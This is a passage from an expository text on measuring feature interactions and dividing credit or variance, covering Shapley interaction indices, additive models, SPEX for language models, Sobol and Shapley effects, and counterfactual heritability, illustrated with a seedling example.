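The weights $\mu(S)$ produce the ordinary Shapley value when $k = 1$, and they force an exact fit when all features are present and when none are. Tsai and colleagues proved that only one index is a best fit of this kind and also satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and efficiency.

All three indices keep linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom. With pairs as the largest groups, they give these scores in centimetres:

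| | Dividends | Grabisch–Roubens | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 2 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 10 | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| Lamp | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Fertiliser and water | 18 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Fertiliser and lamp | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Water and lamp | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | – | – | – |
| Sum | 45 | 81 | 45 | 45 |

Only the dividends reproduce all eight heights. The Shapley–Taylor scores give the exact height for every single treatment but overestimate every pair by 4 cm. The Faith-Shap scores underestimate every single treatment by 2 cm and overestimate every pair by 2 cm. They fit the heights more closely overall than the Shapley–Taylor scores, but they give fertiliser a score of zero even though fertiliser alone adds 2 cm.

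### Eleven people and one task

One index can even show two causes helping each other when another shows them hindering each other. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people and a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair in the group loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so all eleven together produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units.

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
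|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |
| Grabisch–Roubens | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Tsai and colleagues prefer the last row because it comes closest to the 1 and −0.1 in the description of the task. This is reasonable for large groups. But the interaction between two people depends on how many others are there, which a single score for the pair can't show. With nobody else there, they produce 1.9 units together and nothing apart, so their interaction is +1.9. With one other person it is −1.1, since either of them could already have started work with that person. With two or more others it is −0.1. The Grabisch–Roubens index gives equal weight to the ten possible numbers of other people, and the average, (1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1)/10, happens to be zero.

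### Additive models with interaction terms

We can also view these scores as parts of a *generalised additive model*, or GAM. A basic GAM is a sum of functions of any shape, each depending on one feature. A GAM of order $n$ may also contain terms for groups of up to $n$ features.

Bordt and von Luxburg proved a one-to-one correspondence between suitable value functions and ways of writing the model as such a sum. The seedling program becomes $10 + 2f + 10w + 18fw$ when the bare plot is the baseline. It becomes the overall mean plus Fisher's main effects and interaction when the background is a half-watered, half-fertilised field. Choosing how to treat missing features therefore means choosing one of these decompositions.

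They also defined *n-Shapley values*, which fill in the steps between a list of shares and the full decomposition. For the two-treatment seedling, the order-one values are 11 and 19, and the order-two values are 2 and 10 for the treatments and 18 for their interaction. Their most useful result is that if the model is a GAM of order $n$ and the value function is interventional, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of that order are all the same and recover the model's terms. The scores differ only when the list leaves out the model's higher-order terms, as with the 12 cm above.

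The length of the list depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the average size of the interactions in several kinds of classifier, using four datasets with few features. GAMs without interactions were fairly accurate, though a model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex datasets. A model can also contain many interactions that don't improve its accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case based on the most similar known cases, had very large interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

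*InstaSHAP* turns the connection into a test of whether to trust SHAP on a given task: train a GAM without interactions on the same data and see whether it matches the original model. The results varied widely:

| Task | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle hire (normalised squared error) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
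| Bird species in a photograph (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bicycles, the time of day matters differently on working days and at weekends, so the two features need a joint term. For trees, altitude and soil type are correlated, and *InstaSHAP* also counts this overlap in information as an interaction. A few such terms were enough to match the network on both tasks. For birds, even terms that combined neighbouring patches of the photograph left a gap of 18 percentage points. *InstaSHAP* acknowledges that some of that gap may be due to the design of the GAM rather than to missing interactions.

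Failing the test is a good reason for caution, but passing it is weaker evidence, because a pass shows only that the task can be done without interactions, not that the model being explained does it that way. In the earlier example, where every plot in the field was either bare or fully treated, a GAM would pass the test even if the model being explained were $10 + 30fw$.

### Giving the credit to a group

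Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, go further and give interacting features a single joint score. Their example is the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, which Kumar and colleagues had also used. When all three inputs equal 1, each has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets instead gives 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to the group of $X_2$ and $X_3$.

The method finds the groups by testing whether the joint value of two sets of features differs from the sum of their separate values. If it does, the method splits one of the sets in half and repeats the test until it finds the individual features responsible. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The finished groups don't interact with each other, so each group's score is its own value and no averaging is needed.

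For the original seedling, the method assigns 30 cm to fertiliser and water jointly. This is hard to dispute but not very informative, because the method assigns the same joint 30 cm to the variety in which each treatment can partly replace the other. The gardener learns that the treatments interact, but not whether removing one would reduce growth by 2 cm or 20 cm.

Groups can also grow until they contain nearly every feature. Sivill and Flach note that $X_1X_2X_3$ yields one group with one score. The same would happen with $X_1X_2 + X_2X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have no joint term but both interact with $X_2$. An analyst can prevent this by ignoring interactions below some threshold, but Sivill and Flach found that the grouping varied a lot with the threshold when they used the conditional value function. They reported better results than SHAP on three standard datasets in a test that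 removes the features or groups a method ranks highest. The comparison is not quite even, because removing a group takes out more features than removing a single feature.

### Searching for an additive scale

Fisher told Hogben in 1933 that many interactions would disappear if someone measured the trait on a better scale. In December 2025, Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposed a way to find such a scale automatically, called sparse isotonic Shapley regression. It looks for an increasing function $T$ and scores $\beta_j$ such that, for every set $A$ of features,

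$$T(v(A)) \approx \sum_{j \in A} T(\beta_j)$$

"Isotonic" means that $T$ must preserve the order of the values but can otherwise have any shape. "Sparse" means that the analyst limits how many features can have a nonzero score. The method is for explaining a model's overall performance rather than one prediction, so $v(A)$ might be the accuracy a model can achieve using only the features in $A$.

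One of the tests used a model of Boston house prices and two measures of its performance, the negative of its mean squared error and a version that penalises large errors less. After a switch from one measure to the other, distance from employment centres rose from a minor place in the conventional Shapley ranking to the top, and several other features' scores became negative. The new scores hardly changed, which is a real improvement for anyone who has no reason to prefer either measure. But the second measure is an increasing function of the first, and the method fits $T$ using only the order of the values, so this stability is expected and doesn't show that the scale it found is the right one.

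For the seedlings, the method has the same problem as before: many scales make the treatments' effects add up, and they give fertiliser different shares. The method fixes the overall size of the scores but not their ratio. The answer is usually better determined in a real application, where there are more features and so more conditions that the same curve must satisfy.

Jialai She suspects that much apparent interaction comes from how analysts define the value function, not from the model. This is plausible for measures of accuracy, whose units are partly chosen by convention, but less so for a height in centimetres or a number of cancer cases, where people care about the original units.

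### What a longer report costs

A model with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups in all. Few readers could use even the pair scores. Computing the scores also takes many runs of the model. For film reviews cut to 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores to a set accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and about 4,000 for Grabisch–Roubens.

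Interactions among many features are hard to estimate precisely. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a multidimensional checkerboard function, whose output consists of a single interaction. They could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but with seven they could only detect it reliably, because a precise estimate would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. Using too few samples also produced spurious interactions among smaller groups of features, which a reader would have no way to recognise as spurious.

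Reporting interactions does not remove the dependence on a baseline either. For the same 40 cm seedling, the interaction between fertiliser and water is 18 cm compared with a bare plot, 4.5 cm compared with a half-watered field and 0.9 cm compared with a field where nine plots in ten get water. Changing the baseline can also change the interaction's sign. Compared with an unfertilised watered seedling, adding fertiliser gains 20 cm and withholding water loses 10 cm, but doing both loses 8 cm, so the interaction is −8 − 20 + 10 = −18 cm. Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement, as Fisher's use of logarithms illustrates.

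A list of interactions still has one advantage over a list of shares. Someone who knows the baseline or the mix of plots can recover the four heights from any of these complete lists, and then answer a question about a different baseline.

### Interactions in language models

These difficulties would be tolerable if most interactions were negligible. Language models are a demanding test, because their inputs contain hundreds of words and the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

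SPEX runs the model many times with different words hidden and writes the output as a sum of terms for groups of words. It assumes that most terms are close to zero. To find the large terms without checking every group, it chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. By its formula, an input of 1,000 words takes tens of thousands of runs, instead of $2^{1000}$ for an exact calculation. *ProxySPEX* (2025) puts the limit of an earlier general framework for interaction scores at about 20 features.

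Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two sets of reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random parts of the input were hidden:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat f - f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $\hat f$ the explanation's prediction and $\bar f$ the average output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features one at a time. A small number of terms was enough for this, and most of them involved fewer than five inputs.

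This is encouraging evidence that a short report can be fairly accurate, but the search was set up to find groups of up to about five, so it is weak evidence about larger ones. Both models are small by the standards of 2026. The number of interactions also depends on how one writes them down. SPEX uses Fourier terms. For the seedlings, these are the mean, main effects and interaction that Fisher's method finds in a balanced field. The 12 cm that requires fertiliser, water and a lamp is a single dividend, but in Fourier form it becomes eight terms of 1.5 cm each.

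The measure of faithfulness has a similar origin. It is the share of the variance that an explanation accounts for when every combination of hidden words is equally likely, so about half the words are hidden in a typical trial. An explanation of the original seedlings with no interaction term scores 1 − 20.25/140.75 = 0.86, but it gives the loss from removing a watered seedling's fertiliser as 11 cm, when the actual loss is 20 cm.

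## Dividing variance again, 1993 to 2026

Engineers often have only rough values for a simulation's inputs, such as the strength of a material or the flow of a river. In *global sensitivity analysis*, they run the simulation many times with different inputs to find which ones cause most of the variation in the output. The method explains variation across many runs rather than a single prediction, so it is closer to Fisher's work on variance than to SHAP. Statisticians brought Shapley values into the field in 2014, and have since used the field's measures to redefine heritability.

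### Sobol's two indices

Sensitivity analysis rests on a result that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. If the inputs are independent, any function of them with a finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each set $S$ of inputs:

$$f(X) = \sum_{S} f_S(X_S) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(f(X)) = \sum_{S} \sigma_S^2$$

The term for the empty set is the overall mean. The term for any other set is the function's average given the values of the inputs in that set, minus the terms for all the smaller sets inside it. The variance of the term for set $S$ is $\sigma_S^2$. For seedlings in a field where all four treatments are equally common, the variances are 30.25 for fertiliser, 90.25 for water and 20.25 for their interaction, the same as Fisher's method gives. Hoeffding's version also works for any number of inputs, including continuous ones.

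In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol used this decomposition to measure the importance of inputs. An input's *first-order index* is the share of the variance due to its main effect, which is 21.5% for fertiliser and 64.1% for water. Its *total index* also includes every interaction it takes part in, which gives 35.9% for fertiliser and 78.5% for water. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, credit the total index to a 1996 paper by Homma and Saltelli. The first-order indices sum to 86% because they omit the interaction, and the total indices sum to 114% because they count it twice. Total indices would count an interaction among three inputs three times.

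Both indices describe what happens to the variance when someone fixes an input. Suppose the gardener waters either every plot or none. The variance falls from 140.75 to 100 if every plot is watered and to 1 if none is, or to 50.5 on average. The average reduction of 90.25 is 64.1% of the original variance, which is water's first-order share. The remaining 50.5 is 35.9%, which is fertiliser's total share.

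This shows that Fisher's first answer to Hogben was partly right. He had said that raising all the flies at the same temperature would reduce the variance by temperature's share. In Krafka's data, the variances at the two temperatures average 32% less than the original variance, which matches temperature's share. Fisher's answer was therefore correct on average if the temperature is chosen at random. But it was wrong for each of the two temperatures, and anyone who can control the temperature will choose one of them.

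### Shapley effects

The statistician Art Owen proposed a way to make the shares sum to 100% in 2014. He treated the inputs as players and defined the value of a group as the variance it explains:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

Fertiliser alone explains 30.25 of the variance in the balanced field, water alone explains 90.25, and together they explain all 140.75. The pair's dividend is therefore 20.25, the variance of the interaction. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate Owen's theorem that, for independent inputs, the Shapley value divides each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved:

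$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}$$

Other researchers later named these values *Shapley effects*. They always lie between the first-order and total indices:

| | Fertiliser | Water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 21.5% | 64.1% | 85.6% |
| Shapley effect | 28.7% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Total index | 35.9% | 78.5% | 114.4% |

Variances can't be negative, so an input's effects can't cancel out here as they can in the attribution of a single prediction. In the university example, gender had a Shapley value of zero for a woman applying to department A, but across all four kinds of applicant it has a Shapley effect of 50%.

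But the equal split is still a convention. Fertiliser's first-order and total indices describe what happens to the variance when the gardener fixes one of the treatments. Fertiliser's Shapley effect is halfway between the two indices, and describes an actual change in variance only if the gardener fixes the treatments in a random order.

### Inputs that vary together

Hoeffding's decomposition requires independent inputs, which are rare outside designed experiments. Owen and Prieur explain that the usual extension to dependent inputs may not exist if some combinations of input values never occur, and that it can give an input negative importance. Shapley effects avoid both problems, because $v(S)$, the variance explained by the inputs in $S$, is defined even if some combinations are missing, and never falls when another input is added to $S$.

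In a field where half the plots get both treatments and half get neither, either treatment alone predicts the height perfectly, so each has a first-order index of 100%. Neither adds any information once the other is known, so each has a total index of zero. The Shapley effects are 50% each. Owen and Prieur consider equal shares reasonable in such cases because the output is a function of either input alone.

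Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, argue against splitting credit equally between two identical inputs, because it matters why they are identical. If someone uploads an unauthorised copy of a video, the original creator deserves the credit. If a television presenter reads out a computer's weather forecast, the computer model deserves the credit for its accuracy. An equal split cannot reflect these differences because it uses only the joint distribution of the inputs and the output.

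Like the average $R^2$ in regression, a Shapley effect can be positive for an input that doesn't change the output but is correlated with one that does. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that when inputs are dependent, a Shapley effect reflects both interactions and correlations. The effect alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an input itself changes the output.

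Cho and Joseph favour *proportional marginal effects*, a rule that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024. It also averages over orders, but weights them unequally, so an input with almost no effect of its own gets almost no credit. One of Cho and Joseph's examples is the function $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_2$ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 20%, but its share under the proportional rule is 0.00005%. Cho and Joseph extend the rule to noisy data by first selecting the inputs that appear to matter and then dividing the variance among those.

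This is an improvement for anyone who wants to ignore inputs that merely accompany others. But the rule also changes the shares of independent inputs, which don't have this problem. In the balanced field it divides the variance in proportion to the total indices, giving fertiliser 31.4% and water 68.6%. Fertiliser, the weaker treatment, gets 13.9 of the interaction's 20.25, whereas the Shapley rule gives it half. The seedlings provide no reason to prefer either division.

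### An imaginary twin

Gao and Zhao based their own measure, *counterfactual explainability*, on a thought experiment about twins. Imagine that everyone has a non-identical twin with a new set of genes, drawn at random from the population, and exactly the same environment. The more people differ from these twins, the more their genes matter:

$$\xi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Y(G,E) - Y(G',E)\bigr)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Y(G,E)\bigr)}$$

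Here $Y(G,E)$ is the trait that genes $G$ produce in environment $E$, and $G'$ is the new set of genes. The denominator is the variance of the difference between two unrelated people, so $\xi$ is 1 if the twins differ as much as unrelated people do and 0 if they never differ.

The same comparison works for fertiliser. Pick a plot at random from the balanced field, leave its water alone and toss a coin to decide again whether to fertilise it. Half the time nothing changes. Otherwise the height changes by 2 cm on a dry plot or 20 cm on a watered one, so the average squared change is

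$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12\,(2^2 + 20^2) = 101$$

Dividing by 2 × 140.75 gives fertiliser's total index, 35.9%. The two measures are equal whenever the causes are independent, do not affect each other and fully determine the outcome.

Gao and Zhao use the function $Y = W_1W_2$ to show what a main effect can miss. Each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. A hallway lamp with two switches behaves like this if it is on when both switches are up or both are down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so both first-order indices are zero. But flipping either switch always changes the lamp, and both total indices are 100%. In Northcott's greenhouse, a milder case, the strain of plant had no main effect, so ANOVA ranked it last, but its total index is 80%.

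Gao and Zhao leave the interaction undivided. They draw the variance as overlapping circles, which for the seedlings would show 21.5% due to fertiliser alone, 64.1% to water alone and 14.4% to their interaction. They also prove that the total index is, up to a constant, the only measure that satisfies a set of axioms. One axiom requires the causes together to account for the whole outcome, but none requires their separate scores to sum to it. So these axioms, unlike Shapley's, don't require splitting the interaction.

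### Adding a causal graph

When causes affect each other, Gao and Zhao require a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable in it depends on the variables that cause it and on an independent source of variation of its own. To measure a variable's importance, they redraw only its own source of variation and let the consequences follow. Their calculations for $Y = W_1W_2$ show how much depends on the graph. In terms of the lamp, the results are:

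| How two people set the switches | First switch | Second switch |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |
| The second person sees the first switch and tosses a coin to decide whether to match it | 0% | 100% |
| The first person sees the second switch and tosses a coin to decide whether to match it | 100% | 0% |

The data look the same in all three cases because the switches are up or down independently of each other. In the second row, the first person has no influence on the lamp because the second person compensates for whatever the first does. Someone who has only records of the switches and the lamp can't tell which row is correct. Gao and Zhao accept that people with different causal beliefs will reach different explanations.

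Even with a correct graph, dividing the variance doesn't show what each cause does to the outcome. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin to decide which plots to water, and the sprinkler automatically adds fertiliser, so the field contains only bare and fully treated plots. Water then gets 100% and fertiliser gets 0%, because fertiliser has no variation of its own. This division correctly identifies the coin toss as the reason the plots differ, but a watered seedling would be 20 cm shorter without fertiliser. The measure identifies something like what Waters calls an actual difference maker.

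Gao and Zhao applied their method to income data from 36,566 American-born adults in 1994 and a similar sample from 2018. In their graph, sex and race affect education, and all three affect income. Together, the three factors usually explained 10–15% of the variance in log income. Education explained between 5.4% and 15.7%, depending on age group and year, and sex between 1.3% and 9.3%. A third to a half of the figure for sex came from its interaction with education, which suggests that men and women gain different amounts from more schooling.

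Race explained little or none of the variance, but it may still have made a large difference to the people affected. A factor that lowers the log income of a tenth of the population by half a standard deviation accounts for only about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 2% of the variance. The estimates are also uncertain, since Gao and Zhao report that other ways of fitting the model gave considerably different results.

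### Counterfactual heritability

In *Heritability: a counterfactual perspective* (May 2026), Lei, Shi and colleagues applied the twin comparison to heritability. They argue that heritability is a causal idea, but that most existing definitions describe only statistical associations or depend on a particular model. Their *counterfactual heritability* is $\xi$ with genes as the cause.

Counterfactual heritability counts all of the interaction between genes and environment as genetic, because a plant with different genes would also respond differently to water, and the comparison includes that change. In 1935 Fisher had complained that the usual method did the opposite and assigned interaction to the non-genetic side. If the two rows of the seedling table are varieties instead of fertiliser treatments, the broad-sense heritability of height is 0.21 and its counterfactual heritability is 0.36.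 The environment's score by the same method is 0.785, which includes the same interaction. The two scores therefore add up to more than 1, so subtracting counterfactual heritability from 1 does not give the environment's score.

The difference is largest when a gene has no average effect. Suppose people without a gene grow to 170 cm in any home, while carriers grow to 180 cm in good homes and 160 cm in bad ones. If half the population carries the gene and half of each group has a good home, both groups average 170 cm, so broad-sense and narrow-sense heritability are both zero. But in either kind of home, the gene changes a person's height by 10 cm, and the counterfactual heritability is 0.5.

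Lei and colleagues give a more general version:

$$Y = \beta g E_2 + E_1$$

Here $g$ is 1 for carriers and 0 for others, with equal probability, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent environmental influences that are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/4. The gene determines whether $E_2$ has any effect. Both groups have the same average, so the usual heritabilities are zero, but the counterfactual heritability is

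$$\xi = \frac{\beta^2}{4 + 2\beta^2}$$

With $\beta = 2$ this is 4/12, or 0.33.

The gap can also be large for yes-or-no traits. In one of their examples, a trait appears when the sum of two genetic influences and an environmental one exceeds zero. Its narrow-sense heritability is 0.14, its broad-sense heritability 0.30 and its counterfactual heritability 0.85. The influences are additive, but the threshold makes them interact, since whether a gene raises the sum above zero depends on the environment.

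### Why the data give only bounds

Nobody can observe the same person with two different sets of genes in exactly the same environment. Researchers can compare the heights of people with and without a gene, but can't see how tall each carrier would have been without it. Suppose that in both groups half the people are 160 cm tall and half are 180 cm. These data fit a gene that has no effect on anyone, which would make the counterfactual heritability 0. They fit equally well a gene that makes everyone who would have been 160 cm grow to 180 cm and everyone who would have been 180 cm grow to 160 cm, which would make it 1.

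Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the range of values consistent with the data. When the gene has two versions, the value is lowest if changing the gene would preserve everyone's rank, so that the tallest carriers would also have been the tallest non-carriers, and highest if it would reverse the ranks. With more than two genotypes, they can still calculate the lowest value, but finding the highest is an unsolved mathematical problem.

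Measuring the environment narrows the range because it reveals part of the interaction. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the true value is 0.33. The bounds are 0.13 and 1 if $E_2$ is unmeasured, and 0.33 and 0.67 if it is measured. Without that measurement, a larger sample would only make the estimates of the bounds 0.13 and 1 more precise.

This problem doesn't arise for a deterministic program, because an analyst can run it again. Gao and Zhao avoid it in their income data by assuming that ranks are preserved, which makes the answer unique, but they acknowledge that this assumption may be false in practice.

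Lei and colleagues also define a version for a single generation, which compares a person with a sibling whom the same parents might have had. In a simple model without gene–environment interaction, it is exactly half the heritability from the usual twin formula, because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. A twin heritability of 0.8 would correspond to 0.4. The size of the number therefore depends on which alternative genes one has in mind, as in Sober's example of Jane.

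### Putting the genes first

Medical researchers face a related problem when they ask whether genetic data improve a prediction. They usually add the data to a model that already includes factors such as the patient's age and disease stage, and the improvement is often disappointingly small. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues argue in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) that this method underestimates the importance of genes, because genes may affect the outcome through disease stage.

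*Asymmetric Shapley values* average only over orders that respect a known direction of influence. If genes affect the disease stage, genes must enter before it. Other features, such as age, can enter at any point. When there are only two features and one affects the other, only one order is permitted, so the method credits the earlier feature with everything it can predict alone. In the earlier regression example, where fertiliser and water had a correlation of 0.5, averaging over both orders gave fertiliser 34% of the variance. If the gardener gave some plots more water because they had more fertiliser, fertiliser's asymmetric share would be 57%.

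Van de Wiel and colleagues tested the method on 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that ended their relapse-free survival. They trained a model on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169. Its inputs were the activity of 500 genes, some summaries of the genetic data, the tumour's stage and site, and the patient's age and gender. They measured its accuracy by the *C-index*, which is roughly the probability that the model correctly predicts which of two patients will do better. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model scored 0.754, so there was a gain of 0.254 to divide:

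| | Ordinary Shapley value | Asymmetric Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes' share of the gain rises from 51% to 68% when they must enter before the disease stage. Yet a model trained without the genetic data scored 0.731, a loss of only 0.023. That loss is the relevant number for a hospital that already knows the stage and is deciding whether to pay for genetic tests. The larger values may be more useful to a biologist who wants to know whether genes are involved in the disease at all.

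The higher asymmetric score doesn't show that genes cause the relapse. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading even asymmetric Shapley values causally without further assumptions, because their diagram doesn't specify how genes and the other patient characteristics are related. The arrow from genes to disease stage is also an assumption, since the data are measurements of gene activity, which, unlike inherited DNA, can change as a disease progresses. If the disease partly influences gene activity, the method overstates the genes' contribution.

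They suggest that the same method could extend heritability estimates to nonlinear models by dividing $R^2$ instead of the C-index. The method would still split any interaction between features that can enter in either order. If their order is fixed, the later feature would get the whole interaction, as water does when fertiliser comes first.

### What a causal model changes

Lewontin complained that the terms in an analysis of variance balance by construction and don't show what would happen under other conditions. Counterfactual heritability partly answers this complaint, because it is a claim about how people would differ if they had other genes, and a researcher who estimates it must state which causes affect which. A researcher who uses the total index also avoids treating a cause as unimportant just because its average effect is zero.

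But an explicit causal model doesn't prevent the misreading that worried Lewontin most, that a genetic effect can't be changed. In his example of skin colour and discrimination, counterfactual heritability counts the effect on income as genetic because a person with a different gene would have earned more. That is correct by its own definition, but a change in the law could still remove the effect.

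The measures also continue to depend on the population. In the three fields where half the plots get fertiliser and the gardener waters different proportions, fertiliser has these scores:

| Plots watered | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| 90% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The choice of field changes fertiliser's score far more than the choice of measure does. Lei and colleagues call dependence on the population "a feature", because heritability is a concept from population genetics. This is a fair defence when explaining why the members of a population differ. It doesn't help someone who intends to change the population's environment, because all three columns would then need recalculating. The gardener would need the seedlings' norm of reaction to recalculate them.
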